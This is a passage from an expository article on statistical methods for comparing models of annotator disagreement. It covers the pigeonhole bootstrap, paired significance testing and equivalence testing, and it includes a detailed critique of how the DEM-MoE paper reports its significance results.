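The next two studies examined how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted the simulator to seven real datasets and found that with 1,000 items, MAE needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. They computed MAE between the average human rating of each item and the model's average response. They named the assumption that ratings are independent across items as a key limitation, and noted that it holds if each rater annotates at most one item.

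*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to categories such as toxic and not toxic. For every dataset, at least one measure could separate the two models with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. The best number of ratings per item depended on the measure. Accuracy against the majority label did best with very few, while a measure that compared whole distributions usually did better with many.

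*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares the choice to judging a restaurant. A researcher can ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, or ask 20 people to try the same 50 meals. The second plan collects 1,000 opinions from only 20 people, so if several of them happen to dislike spice, all 50 meals get lower marks. Simulators up to then had generated each opinion independently, so they captured the benefit of asking 20 people about every meal but not the shared error from asking the same 20 each time.

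### The pigeonhole bootstrap

Statisticians studied this problem long before NLP researchers did. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses a method that draws the rows and columns of a table separately and keeps the cells where they meet. S1 applies the same idea to a full table. Owen showed that the method also works when most cells are empty and when some people or items are much more variable than others.

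With empty cells, the variance formula needs the average amount of overlap between ratings. Let $n$ be the number of ratings. For each rating, count how many ratings the same annotator gave, including the rating itself, and call the average of these counts $\nu_A$. Let $\nu_I$ be the corresponding average for items. Then

$$\text{Var}(\text{MAE}) = \frac{\nu_A\sigma_A^2 + \nu_I\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2}{n}$$

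In a full table, $\nu_A = N$ and $\nu_I = K$, which gives the earlier formula. Uneven workloads raise the overlap. If one person gave 100 ratings and another gave 10, the average is 55 ratings per person, but $\nu_A = (100^2 + 10^2)/110 = 92$ because most ratings come from the busier person.

Owen's example was about 100 million film ratings by Netflix customers. The average film had about 5,700 ratings, but $\nu_I$ was about 56,200 because a few popular films received so many of the ratings. A bootstrap of single ratings would therefore have made the part of the variance that comes from differences between films about 56,200 times too small.

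The pigeonhole bootstrap has the opposite fault: it gives a variance that is somewhat too large. On average, its estimate is close to

$$\frac{(\nu_A + 2)\sigma_A^2 + (\nu_I + 2)\sigma_I^2 + 3\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method of this general kind is exact for crossed data, so no refinement can remove the problem entirely. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, argue that an estimate up to three times too large is far more acceptable than one that may be 56,200 times too small.

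How much this conservatism matters depends on the shape of the ratings table. The next table applies the illustrative variances to three designs from earlier sections.

| Design | $\nu_A$ | $\nu_I$ | Single-rating bootstrap | Correct standard error | Pigeonhole bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123 | 0.0033 | 0.0212 | 0.0217 |
| POPQUORN offensiveness | 50 | 8.7 | 0.0061 | 0.0145 | 0.0169 |
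| Jury learning test set | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.0044 | 0.0053 | 0.0082 |

The values of $\nu$ in the last two rows are simple averages of ratings per annotator and per item, so they are slightly too low. On DICES, the pigeonhole bootstrap is almost exact, while the single-rating bootstrap is too inaccurate to use. On the jury learning test set, where each person had only about two ratings, the single-rating bootstrap gives an estimate 16% too low and the pigeonhole bootstrap gives one 55% too high. The rough margins given earlier for the jury learning groups ignored dependence, and this calculation suggests they were modestly off.

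Owen also mentions a correction. The pigeonhole bootstrap overestimates the variance by about twice the variance from the single-rating bootstrap, so a researcher can run both and subtract that amount. For the jury learning test set, the corrected variance is $0.0082^2 - 2 \times 0.0044^2$, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.0053. With real data the corrected variance can be negative, and then the researcher has to use the wider, uncorrected pigeonhole interval.

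### Dividing a fixed budget

Researchers can also use the variance formula to decide how to allocate a limited number of ratings to get a precise per-annotator MAE. Here are five ways to collect 1,000 ratings, again using the illustrative variances.

| Design | Items | People | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people rate 10 items | 10 | 100 | 0.069 |
| The same 20 people rate 50 items | 50 | 20 | 0.057 |
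| Five people rate each of 10 batches of 20 items | 200 | 50 | 0.037 |
| Five new people rate each of 200 items | 200 | 1,000 | 0.025 |
| One new person rates each of 1,000 items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.022 |

The first design gave the lowest p-value under S1 in the simulation. For per-annotator MAE it is the worst of the five, with a standard error about three times that of the last design. The advice to collect more than ten ratings per item therefore doesn't apply to this measure. Using more items and more people reduces the standard error.

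If every person rates every item, the best ratio of items to people is the ratio of the two variances, $N/K = \sigma_I^2/\sigma_A^2$. With equal variances, 1,000 ratings should come from about 32 people and 32 items. In a table the size of DICES, doubling the conversations would lower the standard error only from 0.021 to 0.020, while doubling the people would lower it to 0.017. With 123 people, it would not fall below 0.018 even with unlimited conversations.

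Recruiting a new person for every rating is seldom practical, because each person has to read the instructions and fill in a demographic questionnaire. A model that learns from someone's earlier ratings also needs several ratings from that person. Aroyo and colleagues had everyone rate every conversation so that they could compare groups with more confidence. In a full table like this, differences in difficulty that affect all groups alike cancel out, whereas in the toxicity data one group may have received harder comments.

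### A procedure for per-annotator MAE

The first decision is what the bootstrap should draw, and this depends on where the result is supposed to apply.

| The result should apply to | Draw |
|---|---|
| The same annotators and new items | Items, each with all its ratings |
| New annotators and the same items | Annotators, each with all their ratings |
| New annotators and new items | Annotators and items separately |

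A jury learning system that draws its jurors from a fixed pool belongs in the first row. Most published claims that one model predicts people better than another belong in the last row, because readers will assume they hold for other people and texts. None of these choices accounts for variation between training runs, which needs to be resampled or reported separately.

If no annotator worked on more than one batch, drawing whole batches with all their ratings accounts for both ratings that share an item and ratings that share an annotator. S3 has further steps because it simulates datasets of other sizes, which isn't necessary for an interval on an existing test set. If annotators worked on several batches, as in the toxicity data, one can draw batches instead of items and draw annotators separately.

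For new annotators and new items, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the absolute error of each model on every test rating, and subtract one from the other. Store the difference with the annotator and the item. Compute any baseline, such as the mean of other people's ratings, at this point and not inside the bootstrap. A resample can contain two copies of one rating, and a baseline that leaves out only one copy would use the other to predict it.
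2. Draw as many annotators as the test set has, with replacement. Separately, draw as many items as it has.
3. Give each rating a weight equal to the number of times its annotator was drawn multiplied by the number of times its item was drawn.
4. Divide the weighted sum of the differences by the sum of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, sort the results and read off the interval as before.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates the third step with a participant drawn twice and an item drawn three times, so their shared rating counts six times. Empty cells can stay empty. In the toy table at the start, suppose a resample includes annotator A once, C twice, items 1 and 3 once each and item 4 twice. Item 4 has no ratings from A or C, so it adds nothing. A's two ratings count once and C's two ratings count twice, which makes six ratings instead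 of the original nine. The model's errors are 1 and 1 for A and 2 and 0 for C, so its MAE in this resample is (1 + 1 + 4 + 0)/6 = 1.00. The sum must be divided by the six ratings in the resample, since dividing by nine would wrongly give 0.67.

For very large datasets, random weights are a shortcut that can replace the draws in step 2. Owen and Eckles give each annotator and each item an independent random weight with a mean and variance of 1, for example 0 or 2 with equal probability, and weight each rating by the product of its annotator's and item's weights. The result is nearly the same, and a computer can process the ratings in any order.

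A few resamples are enough for a rough estimate of a standard error. Owen used ten to compare Netflix ratings from Sundays and Tuesdays. The Sunday average was 0.02 points higher, and the difference across the ten resamples averaged about eight times its standard deviation, which was convincing even though he had picked the largest of 21 comparisons between days. The percentile interval needs many more resamples because its ends depend on the few most extreme results. The random error in each end is about 4% of the margin with 1,000 resamples and a little over 1% with 10,000. Since the predictions already exist and each repetition only recomputes a weighted average, 10,000 is a sensible default, although using more resamples does not make up for having few annotators in a group.

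## Stars and circles in the DEM-MoE comparison

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, by Yinuo Xu, Veronica Derricks, Allison Earl and David Jurgens (preprint August 2025, published July 2026), has a figure comparing the per-annotator MAE of six models on five datasets, with error bars and symbols for statistical significance. A star marks each demographic axis on which the researchers' own model, DEM-MoE, is significantly better than the next best model, and a circle marks each axis on which it is "statistically equivalent" to the best. DEM-MoE often had the lowest error, but the preprint leaves out most of the information needed to check the symbols.

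The new model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts, and a gate scores them using the text, the annotator and their demographic attributes. The two or three experts with the highest scores process the input, and a weighted combination of their outputs gives the predicted rating.

Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with five other models. Two appeared in earlier sections: the jury learning model, here with a newer text encoder, and a LLaMA model fine-tuned as in *Beyond Demographics*. A third uses only the text, and a fourth models individual annotators without demographic information. The fifth is matrix factorization, a method from recommender systems that uses only the table of ratings. Because the test texts are new, it has no ratings of them to learn from and can do little more than predict each annotator's usual rating.

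### Wins, ties and losses

Four of the datasets have also appeared before. For the fifth, on patient-centered communication (PCC), 589 people read extracts from conversations between doctors and men with prostate cancer. They imagined themselves as the patient and rated, for example, how supportive the doctor was.

| Dataset | Annotator overlap | Agreement | Ratings per attribute combination | Result for DEM-MoE |
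|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 40% | 0.27 | 213 | Best on every axis |
| Offensiveness | 92% | 0.29 | 74 | Best on every axis except race |
| PCC | 87% | 0.29 | 16 | Best on every axis except gender, where it tied |
| Politeness | 91% | 0.44 | 85 | Tied with the best on gender and education |
| Safety | 85% | 0.24 | 897 | LLaMA was best |

The agreement column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Xu and colleagues argue that DEM-MoE does best when annotators disagree, when demographics predict their ratings, and when each combination of attributes has many ratings.

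The third condition does not fit the results. Xu and colleagues contrast 213 ratings per combination on Toxicity with 44 on Politeness, but the 44 appears to come from a mistake in their dataset table, which swaps the rating counts of the two POPQUORN tasks. Pei and Jurgens collected 25,042 politeness ratings (85 per combination) and 13,036 offensiveness ratings (74 per combination). With the corrected counts, DEM-MoE lost on the dataset with the most ratings per combination and won on the one with the fewest.

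Disagreement alone doesn't explain the pattern either, because Safety has the lowest agreement of all the datasets. Demographics predict ratings only weakly in Safety, so the first two conditions together fit the pattern. But five datasets are too few to test an explanation with two conditions.

### Known and unknown annotators in the same bar

The overlap column presumably gives the share of test annotators who also have ratings in the training data. Xu and colleagues write that they split the data by text, but a split by text alone would produce more overlap than the column shows. Everyone in the safety data rated all 350 conversations, so however the conversations are split, all 123 people should appear in both the training and test sets, an overlap of 100%. In the toxicity data, each person rated at least 20 comments, so hardly anyone would have all of them in the test set. The researchers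 probably also kept some annotators out of training, which would fit their remark that the evaluation covers unfamiliar annotators.

If so, each bar in the figure mixes known and unknown annotators, and on Toxicity about 60% are unknown. DEM-MoE represents every unknown annotator by the same default values, so it has to predict their ratings from the text and their demographics. The jury learning model is often among the second-best models elsewhere but did much worse on Toxicity. In Gordon and colleagues' test on the same ratings, most annotators were known, and including the annotator's identifier reduced the MAE by 0.20. Part of DEM-MoE's lead on Toxicity may therefore come from how the two models handle unknown annotators. An appendix separates known and unknown annotators, but its MAE is calculated at the level of the text, so it can't be compared with the bars.

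### What each bar averages

The caption describes the bars as the mean MAE across demographics, which could be a pooled average or one that weights each group equally. The appendix lists the fine-tuned LLaMA's MAE on each axis, and these figures make the equally weighted average much more likely.

Every annotator has both a gender and a race, so pooled averages for gender and race would cover almost the same ratings and be almost identical. On offensiveness, however, LLaMA's average error was 0.708 for gender and 0.565 for race. Missing answers can't plausibly explain this gap, because Pei and Jurgens report that over 95% of the participants filled in the demographic questionnaire. If the race figure left out 5% of the ratings, those ratings would need an average error of 0.565 + 0.143/0.05 = 3.4 points to produce this gap, on a scale where the largest possible error is 4.

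The PCC figures lead to the same conclusion. LLaMA's average error was 0.899 for gender and 0.838 for race. The full dataset has 7,524 ratings with a gender category and 7,376 with a race. If the test set has the same proportions and each figure is an average over all the ratings it covers, the ratings that count only toward gender would need an average error of about 3.9 points.

A group-equal average could easily explain the PCC gap. The gender axis has five categories, two of which have only 15 and 8 ratings. The paper labels these counts as annotators, but they add up to far more than 589. Participants saw 15 extracts each, so each of these two categories may be a single person. Together they make up 0.3% of the ratings but 40% of the weight in a group-equal average. If the other three categories had an MAE of 0.838, an unremarkable MAE of 0.99 in these two would raise the gender figure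 to 0.899.

The widths of the intervals are weaker evidence. LLaMA's 95% interval for race on offensiveness is 0.510 to 0.619, a margin of about ±0.055. If a fifth of the ratings were in the test set, and their errors had the standard deviation of 0.7 assumed earlier, drawing single ratings would give a pooled average a margin of only ±0.027. A small group could account for the extra width. Suppose that five racial groups have 1,900, 300, 200, 150 and 20 test ratings. The margin of their group-equal average is

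$$1.96 \times \frac{0.7}{5}\sqrt{\frac{1}{1900}+\frac{1}{300}+\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.07$$

and three quarters of the variance comes from the group of 20. But a pooled average can also have a wide interval if the bootstrap draws annotators and items. With the illustrative variances from the previous section, its margin would be ±0.04.

On PCC, the interval is wide for gender and narrow for race, which has no tiny category. The interval for age is also narrow, although one age category has only 14 ratings. That category may have been absent from the test set, or the researchers may have dropped it.

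Group-equal averaging is therefore an inference, and some axes may also exclude certain groups. The averaging method matters for the circle on PCC because gender is the only axis in that dataset on which DEM-MoE was not significantly better. If two people determine 40% of the gender average, the lack of a significant improvement could reflect how little data there is on them.

### Four missing details

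The latest preprint doesn't state the resampling unit, the number of resamples, the significance test or the equivalence margin. Any of these could change which symbols appear in the figure.

The number of significant differences can depend on the resampling unit. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 66 pairs of models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which came from only 34 documents. The bootstrap found significant differences in 36 pairs when it resampled single questions and in 29 when it resampled clusters of linked documents.

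Bootstrap p-values vary more between runs when there are fewer resamples. For a two-sided p-value near 0.05, the standard error from resampling is about 0.03 with 100 resamples, 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.003 with 10,000. With 100 resamples, rerunning the same bootstrap could easily add or remove a star.

The choice of test matters most for close results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four paired tests to seven pairs of models with similar scores. The tests agreed on six pairs. On the seventh, one test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054, so a star would have depended on which test the researchers used.

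A worse mistake, possible when a study takes its averages and error bars from bootstrap samples, is to treat the resamples as independent observations. Suppose the true standard error of a difference is 0.02 and the observed difference is 0.01, which is half a standard error and could easily be chance. Running a *t*-test on 1,000 resampled differences would divide the standard error by √1000, so the same difference would appear to be about 16 standard errors from zero. More resamples would make it look even more convincing, even with no new ratings. Nothing in the preprint suggests that Xu and colleagues did this, and the circles are some evidence against it, because such a test would hardly ever find a tie.

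Error bars also need a definition. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) calculated its error bars by dividing the standard deviation across resamples by the square root of the sample size. If each resample produces an average score, the standard deviation of those averages is already the standard error, and dividing it by the square root of the sample size makes the bars far too short.

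The equivalence margin applies only to the circles. To show equivalence, researchers must set a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it, for example with the two one-sided tests used in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025).

### Overlapping bars can hide a clear difference

Checking whether two models' error bars overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a comparison when both models predict the same ratings. The following invented example gives the MAE of two models for each of eight annotators.

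| Annotator | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival model | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| New model | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A bootstrap of the annotators gives an interval of about 0.59 to 0.91 for the rival model's error and about 0.52 to 0.84 for the new model's. These intervals mostly overlap, but a bootstrap of the differences between the two models' errors gives an interval of about 0.04 to 0.10, well above zero. The separate intervals are wide because some annotators are much harder to predict than others. The same annotators are hard to predict for both models, so this variation cancels out in the difference.

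In general, if two scores have standard errors $\text{SE}_1$ and $\text{SE}_2$, and a correlation of $\rho$ from one sample to the next, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart. But the difference becomes significant at 2.77 standard errors if the scores are uncorrelated, and at 1.24 if their correlation is 0.8. Overlap is therefore a poor test of significance even for independent samples, and pairing makes it much worse.

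If a second model's interval were as wide as LLaMA's race interval on offensiveness and the correlation were 0.8, a difference of about 0.035 points would be significant, but the bars would overlap up to a difference of 0.109. Anyone judging by the bars alone would miss every significant difference between those two values.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem. Its human and LLM forecasters all predicted the outcomes of the same 30 projects. The study resampled the projects 10,000 times and calculated the difference between two forecasters' scores each time, instead of comparing their separate intervals.

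### A paired test of superiority

With a few additions, the paired bootstrap from the previous section can test whether the new model beats one rival on one demographic axis. Before looking at the test results, the researcher chooses the rival, the type of average and the significance level. To weight groups equally, the researcher averages the paired differences within each group and then averages the group means, both on the real test set and on every resample. If each difference is the rival's absolute error minus the new model's, the new model is significantly better at the 5% level when the 95% interval lies entirely above zero.

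When the observed gain is positive, an approximate two-sided p-value is twice the share of resamples with a difference of zero or less. This p-value is below 0.05 when the 95% interval excludes zero, because both happen when fewer than 2.5% of the resamples have a difference of zero or less.

If a group has only one annotator, the group is missing from about 37% of the resamples. The group-equal average then covers one group fewer, so the score doesn't measure the same thing in every resample. The researcher has to decide beforehand which groups are large enough to include.

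A permutation test is another way to get the p-value. It assumes the two models are interchangeable, so swapping their errors for any annotator would have been just as likely as the actual result. Each swap reverses the sign of that annotator's difference, so the eight annotators above allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. The average difference is at least 0.07 away from zero in only four of them: the actual combination, the same combination but with D's difference positive, and those two with every sign reversed. The p-value is therefore 4/256 = 0.016.

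With more annotators, a computer can try 10,000 random combinations instead of all of them. The test can't reach significance if there are very few annotators. For example, five annotators allow only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.063.

The permutation test is attractive for small datasets because it doesn't need to estimate how the score varies across samples, but it handles a table of annotators and texts less well than the bootstrap. Swapping all of one annotator's errors together accounts for the similarity among that annotator's ratings, but not for the texts that several annotators rated. The p-value then applies to new annotators rating the same texts. Swapping by text instead gives a p-value that applies to the same annotators rating new texts. For a claim about new annotators and new texts, the bootstrap over both is better, and the permutation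 test can serve as a check.

Both tests compare trained models, so a difference between two models could come from their settings as well as their designs. Xu and colleagues tuned DEM-MoE's settings on each dataset but took LLaMA's from *Beyond Demographics*. A more thorough search might have improved LLaMA, and tests on the finished predictions can't rule this out. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed better settings for some of the models.

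### The next best model is not always the hardest to beat

A star in the figure means that DEM-MoE significantly outperformed the rival with the lowest MAE. It doesn't follow that DEM-MoE significantly outperformed the others, because some differences are more uncertain than others. An invented example:

| | Gain of the new model | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the next best model | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
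| Over the third best model | 0.04 | 0.025 | −0.01 to 0.09 |

The next best model makes errors similar to the new model's, so most of the noise cancels out when the two are compared. The third best model makes different errors, so its gap from the new model, though larger, could still be due to chance. A figure that tests only the next best model would show a star, which readers would probably take to mean that the new model beat all the others.

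Choosing the rival from the test results produces few false stars by itself. If six equally good models had scores with independent errors of the same size, a particular model would be significantly better than the best of the other five in only about 0.04% of cases, since it would have to beat all five by a wide margin. The rival with the lowest error in a sample usually has a slightly low error by chance, so the comparison tends to understate the new model's gain over it.

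The bias goes the other way if researchers look at the results and then test whichever model won. The winner was probably lucky too, and its lead over the runner-up will tend to shrink on new data. This is not a concern for DEM-MoE if the researchers fixed the final version before they saw the test results, because only their own model could receive a star.

A simple solution is to report all five comparisons. If all five intervals lie above zero, they justify the claim that DEM-MoE is better than every rival. That claim needs no correction for the number of tests, because it already requires every comparison to succeed. Claims about individual rivals or axes may need one. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* used a paired bootstrap for all 15 pairs of its six models and corrected the p-values. Alternatively, the researchers could have named one main rival in advance. The jury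 learning model would have been a natural choice, because they describe it as the closest to their own.

### A significant gain can be tiny

A star also doesn't show how large a gain is. Suppose that a tenth of each dataset is in the test set, which gives about 54,000 test ratings for Toxicity and 755 for PCC, and that the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. Ignoring dependence between ratings, the margin of a pooled difference is ±0.003 points on Toxicity and ±0.029 on PCC. A gain of 0.01 would then get a star on Toxicity but not on PCC, although in both cases it is as small as one prediction in a hundred being a full point closer.

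The minimum useful gain depends on what the model is for. If a team will use a more complex model only when it reduces the MAE by at least 0.05, the interval for the gain should lie above 0.05, not just above zero. A gain of 0.010 with an interval of 0.004 to 0.016 is significant but too small for this team. A gain of 0.06 with an interval of −0.01 to 0.13 isn't significant but may well be large enough, so it makes sense to collect more data.

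In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues report that always predicting the dataset's mean rating gives an MAE of 0.873 on PCC. The fine-tuned LLaMA's MAE is close to this, at 0.899 for gender and 0.838 for race. The comparison is rough because the averages may be weighted differently, but it suggests that LLaMA learned little about these ratings. Matrix factorization, which doesn't use the text, did better than LLaMA on PCC. Beating LLaMA on this dataset is therefore a modest achievement, even if the difference is highly significant.

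On offensiveness, always predicting the mean rating gives an MAE of 0.815, so LLaMA's 0.708 and 0.565 are real improvements, and a further gain over LLaMA would be more meaningful here. Always predicting the median would be a stricter baseline on both datasets.

### Reporting one comparison

The most useful number is the difference between the two models, with its own interval. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) reports this for every comparison. In one case, using an LLM to settle annotators' disagreements raised the F1 score by 2.87 points over one of the individual annotators, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 5.48 and a p-value of 0.030. These figures show that the gain is probably real but that its size is very uncertain, which a star would not show.

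For a comparison of per-annotator MAE, the report should include:

- both models' MAEs, the difference in scale points, and the error of a simple baseline on the same ratings;
- the type of average, with any groups left out and the reason;
- the 95% interval of the paired difference and the exact p-value;
- the resampling unit, the number of resamples and the name of the test;
- how the researchers chose the rival, and whether they did so before seeing the test results;
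- the number of ratings, items and annotators in the test set, with the number of annotators in each group;
- the share of test annotators who had ratings in the training data;
- the number of training runs, and whether the interval accounts for differences between them.

Most of these details fit in a sentence or two. An invented result might read: "On 2,600 offensiveness ratings that 240 known annotators gave to 300 new comments, model A's group-equal MAE across four racial groups was 0.04 points lower than model B's (95% interval 0.01 to 0.07, p = 0.01, paired bootstrap with 10,000 draws of annotators and comments). We chose model B as the main rival before testing, and the smallest group had 18 annotators." The remaining details can go in a table or an appendix. If the researchers release each model's prediction for every rating, with anonymous codes for the annotators and items, readers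 can repeat the test with a different average or resampling unit without retraining the models.

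## Showing that two models are equally good

A circle in the DEM-MoE comparison marks two models as equally accurate. *Beyond Demographics* reports negligible gains for unknown annotators, which could lead readers to a similar conclusion. Researchers often base such claims on a difference that isn't statistically significant, but even a large difference can fail to reach significance when the test set is small or noisy.

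Suppose one model's MAE is really 0.10 points lower than another's, and the paired difference has a standard error of 0.06. The observed difference is significant only if it exceeds 0.12 points, so the test misses the real difference 61% of the time. With half as much independent data, that rises to 78%. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that two models are equally good, because collecting less data makes such a result more likely even when the models differ.

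In an equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that the models differ by an amount that matters, and needs evidence to reject that assumption. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that they are equal. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes the procedure for comparing training methods, and it works the same way for MAE.

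### Two one-sided tests

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the models, here the rival's MAE minus the new model's, so that a positive value is a gain. Let $\delta$ be the equivalence margin. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

The null hypothesis covers two possibilities: the new model is worse by at least the margin, or better by at least the margin. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Donald Schuirmann published in 1987 for comparing drugs, tests each possibility separately. With an observed difference $\hat\Delta$ and a standard error SE, the statistics are

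$$T_- = \frac{\hat\Delta + \delta}{\text{SE}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_+ = \frac{\hat\Delta - \delta}{\text{SE}}$$

At the 5% level, the models count as equivalent if $T_-$ is above 1.645 and $T_+$ is below −1.645. Small samples need slightly larger cut-offs from the *t* distribution. The overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values. Running two tests requires no correction, because the new model can't be both much worse and much better. At most one null hypothesis is therefore true, and a false claim of equivalence requires wrongly rejecting it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

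Both conditions hold exactly when the whole 90% interval, $\hat\Delta \pm 1.645\,\text{SE}$, lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error, which leaves out 5% at each end.

The interval can also come from the paired bootstrap described earlier, with the lowest 5% and highest 5% of the results cut off. A bootstrap that ignores annotators makes equivalence too easy to show because its narrow interval fits inside the margin. The pigeonhole bootstrap gives a wider interval, which makes equivalence harder to show.

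### Four results with a margin of 0.05

The table applies both tests to four invented results, with a margin of 0.05 points of MAE.

| Gain | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant? | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.029 to 0.049 | No | −0.023 to 0.043 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.108 to 0.128 | No | −0.089 to 0.109 | Inconclusive |
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.014 to 0.046 | Yes | 0.017 to 0.043 | Yes |
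| 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.051 to 0.109 | Yes | 0.055 to 0.105 | No |

The top two rows have the same gain, and neither gain is significant. In the first row, $T_-$ is 3.0 and $T_+$ is −2.0, so the p-value for equivalence is 0.023. In the second, the p-value is 0.25, and the data are compatible with a gain or a loss well beyond the margin. With the second row's standard error of 0.06, no observed gain could have shown equivalence, because the 90% interval is 0.20 points wide and must fit within a window of 0.10. Showing equivalence requires a standard error below 0.05/1.645 = 0.030.

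The gain of 0.03 is statistically significant, but the two models also pass the test for equivalence. The new model is almost certainly better, but by less than the smallest difference chosen in advance as important.

In practice, the standard error must be well below 0.030. If the models are exactly equal, a standard error of 0.02 gives a 61% chance of showing that their difference is within 0.05. An 80% chance requires a standard error of 0.017, which takes 78 annotators if gains vary between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example. A margin of 0.02 would take 482 annotators, because the number grows with the inverse square of the margin. These counts assume a true difference of zero. If the new model is 0.02 points better, 78 annotators give only a 54% chance of showing that the difference is within 0.05.

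Non-inferiority is the one-sided form of equivalence. The new model is non-inferior if it is not worse than the rival by more than the margin, so only $T_-$ has to pass. This means the lower end of the 90% interval must lie above $-\delta$. The model with a gain of 0.08 fails the equivalence test because it is too good, but it is clearly non-inferior. Non-inferiority is usually the right test for replacing an expensive model with a cheap one, since higher accuracy is no reason to reject the cheap model.

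### Coherent and scrambled translations

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, needed an equivalence test because their main claim was that something makes no difference. In a common way of evaluating machine translation, raters see a whole document but score each segment (a sentence or a paragraph) from 0 to 100, and the document's score is the average. Researchers assume that raters who see the whole document will take into account how well its segments fit together.

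The study tested this assumption using Korean translations of 23 English documents and scrambled versions in which different translation systems supplied different segments, so that the level of politeness, for example, might change from one sentence to the next. Ten professional translators gave 18,420 ratings to coherent documents, scrambled documents and isolated segments, without knowing that some documents were scrambled. The scrambling was noticeable. When three other readers had to pick which of two passages came from a single translator, they chose the coherent one in 89 of 102 pairs.

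The margin was 3 points. The last column below, which isn't in the paper, gives the end of the interval furthest from zero. Any margin larger than that would have passed.

| Difference in score | Matched pairs | Mean | 90% interval | Smallest passing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent minus scrambled | 308 | −1.00 | −2.05 to 0.04 | 2.05 |
| Coherent minus isolated | 364 | 0.07 | −0.83 to 0.97 | 0.97 |
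| Isolated minus scrambled | 1,249 | −1.09 | −1.65 to −0.52 | 1.65 |

All three comparisons show equivalence within a margin of 3 points, with p-values below 0.001. Kim and colleagues also found equivalence in all three with margins of 5 and 7, but these repeats add no evidence because, as they note, an interval inside ±3 is also inside ±5 and ±7. A smaller margin would have been more informative, since the main comparison does not show equivalence at 2 points.

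The choice of 3 points matters, and Kim and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It is about 0.2 of the scores' standard deviation, which was 13 to 15 points. It is also below the typical magnitude of agreement between raters, which presumably means that two raters of the same segment usually differ by more than 3 points.

Neither reason shows that a difference of 3 points is unimportant. Disagreement between individual raters is a poor guide because it mostly cancels out in averages over hundreds of ratings. Differences between translation systems are a better guide, since the scores are used to rank systems. When the study's ten sets of translations are ordered by their scores on coherent documents, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours are smaller than 3 points. A 2.5-point penalty for incoherence would count as negligible, even though it would be enough to move most systems down a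 rank.

The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they appear to treat the 308 pairs as independent even though the pairs come from ten raters and at most 23 documents. For the ranking intervals, Kim and colleagues resampled whole documents because they expected resampling by segment to understate the variance. If the standard error for the scores were 1.9 times as large, the main comparison would fail at 3 points too.

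These objections don't undermine the study's main conclusion, which depends on only one side of the test. Coherent documents scored a point lower than incoherent ones, whereas they would score higher if raters penalised incoherence. The interval's upper end excludes a penalty larger than 0.04 points. Doubling the standard error would raise that limit to 1.1 points, still well below 3.

The evidence on rankings is weaker. The researchers had decided to count the rankings from coherent and scrambled documents as equivalent if the lower end of the interval for their rank correlation was at least 0.667. The correlation was 0.78, but its interval ran from 0.54 to 0.91, so the rankings didn't meet this criterion. The researchers then relied on an analysis that puts systems in the same cluster when their scores don't differ significantly, and found similar clusters in both conditions. They argue,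 plausibly, that the systems that changed places were nearly tied, but this analysis goes back to treating a non-significant difference as equality.

### Detectable and still equivalent

The comparison of isolated segments with scrambled documents is like the third row of the invented results. Its interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically detectable, but the whole interval lies within the margin. Knopov and Shvai found another such case when they compared two learning rates for a language model on a standard inference task, with 25 matched pairs of training runs. Accuracy differed by 0.40 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52, which is within their margin of one percentage point.

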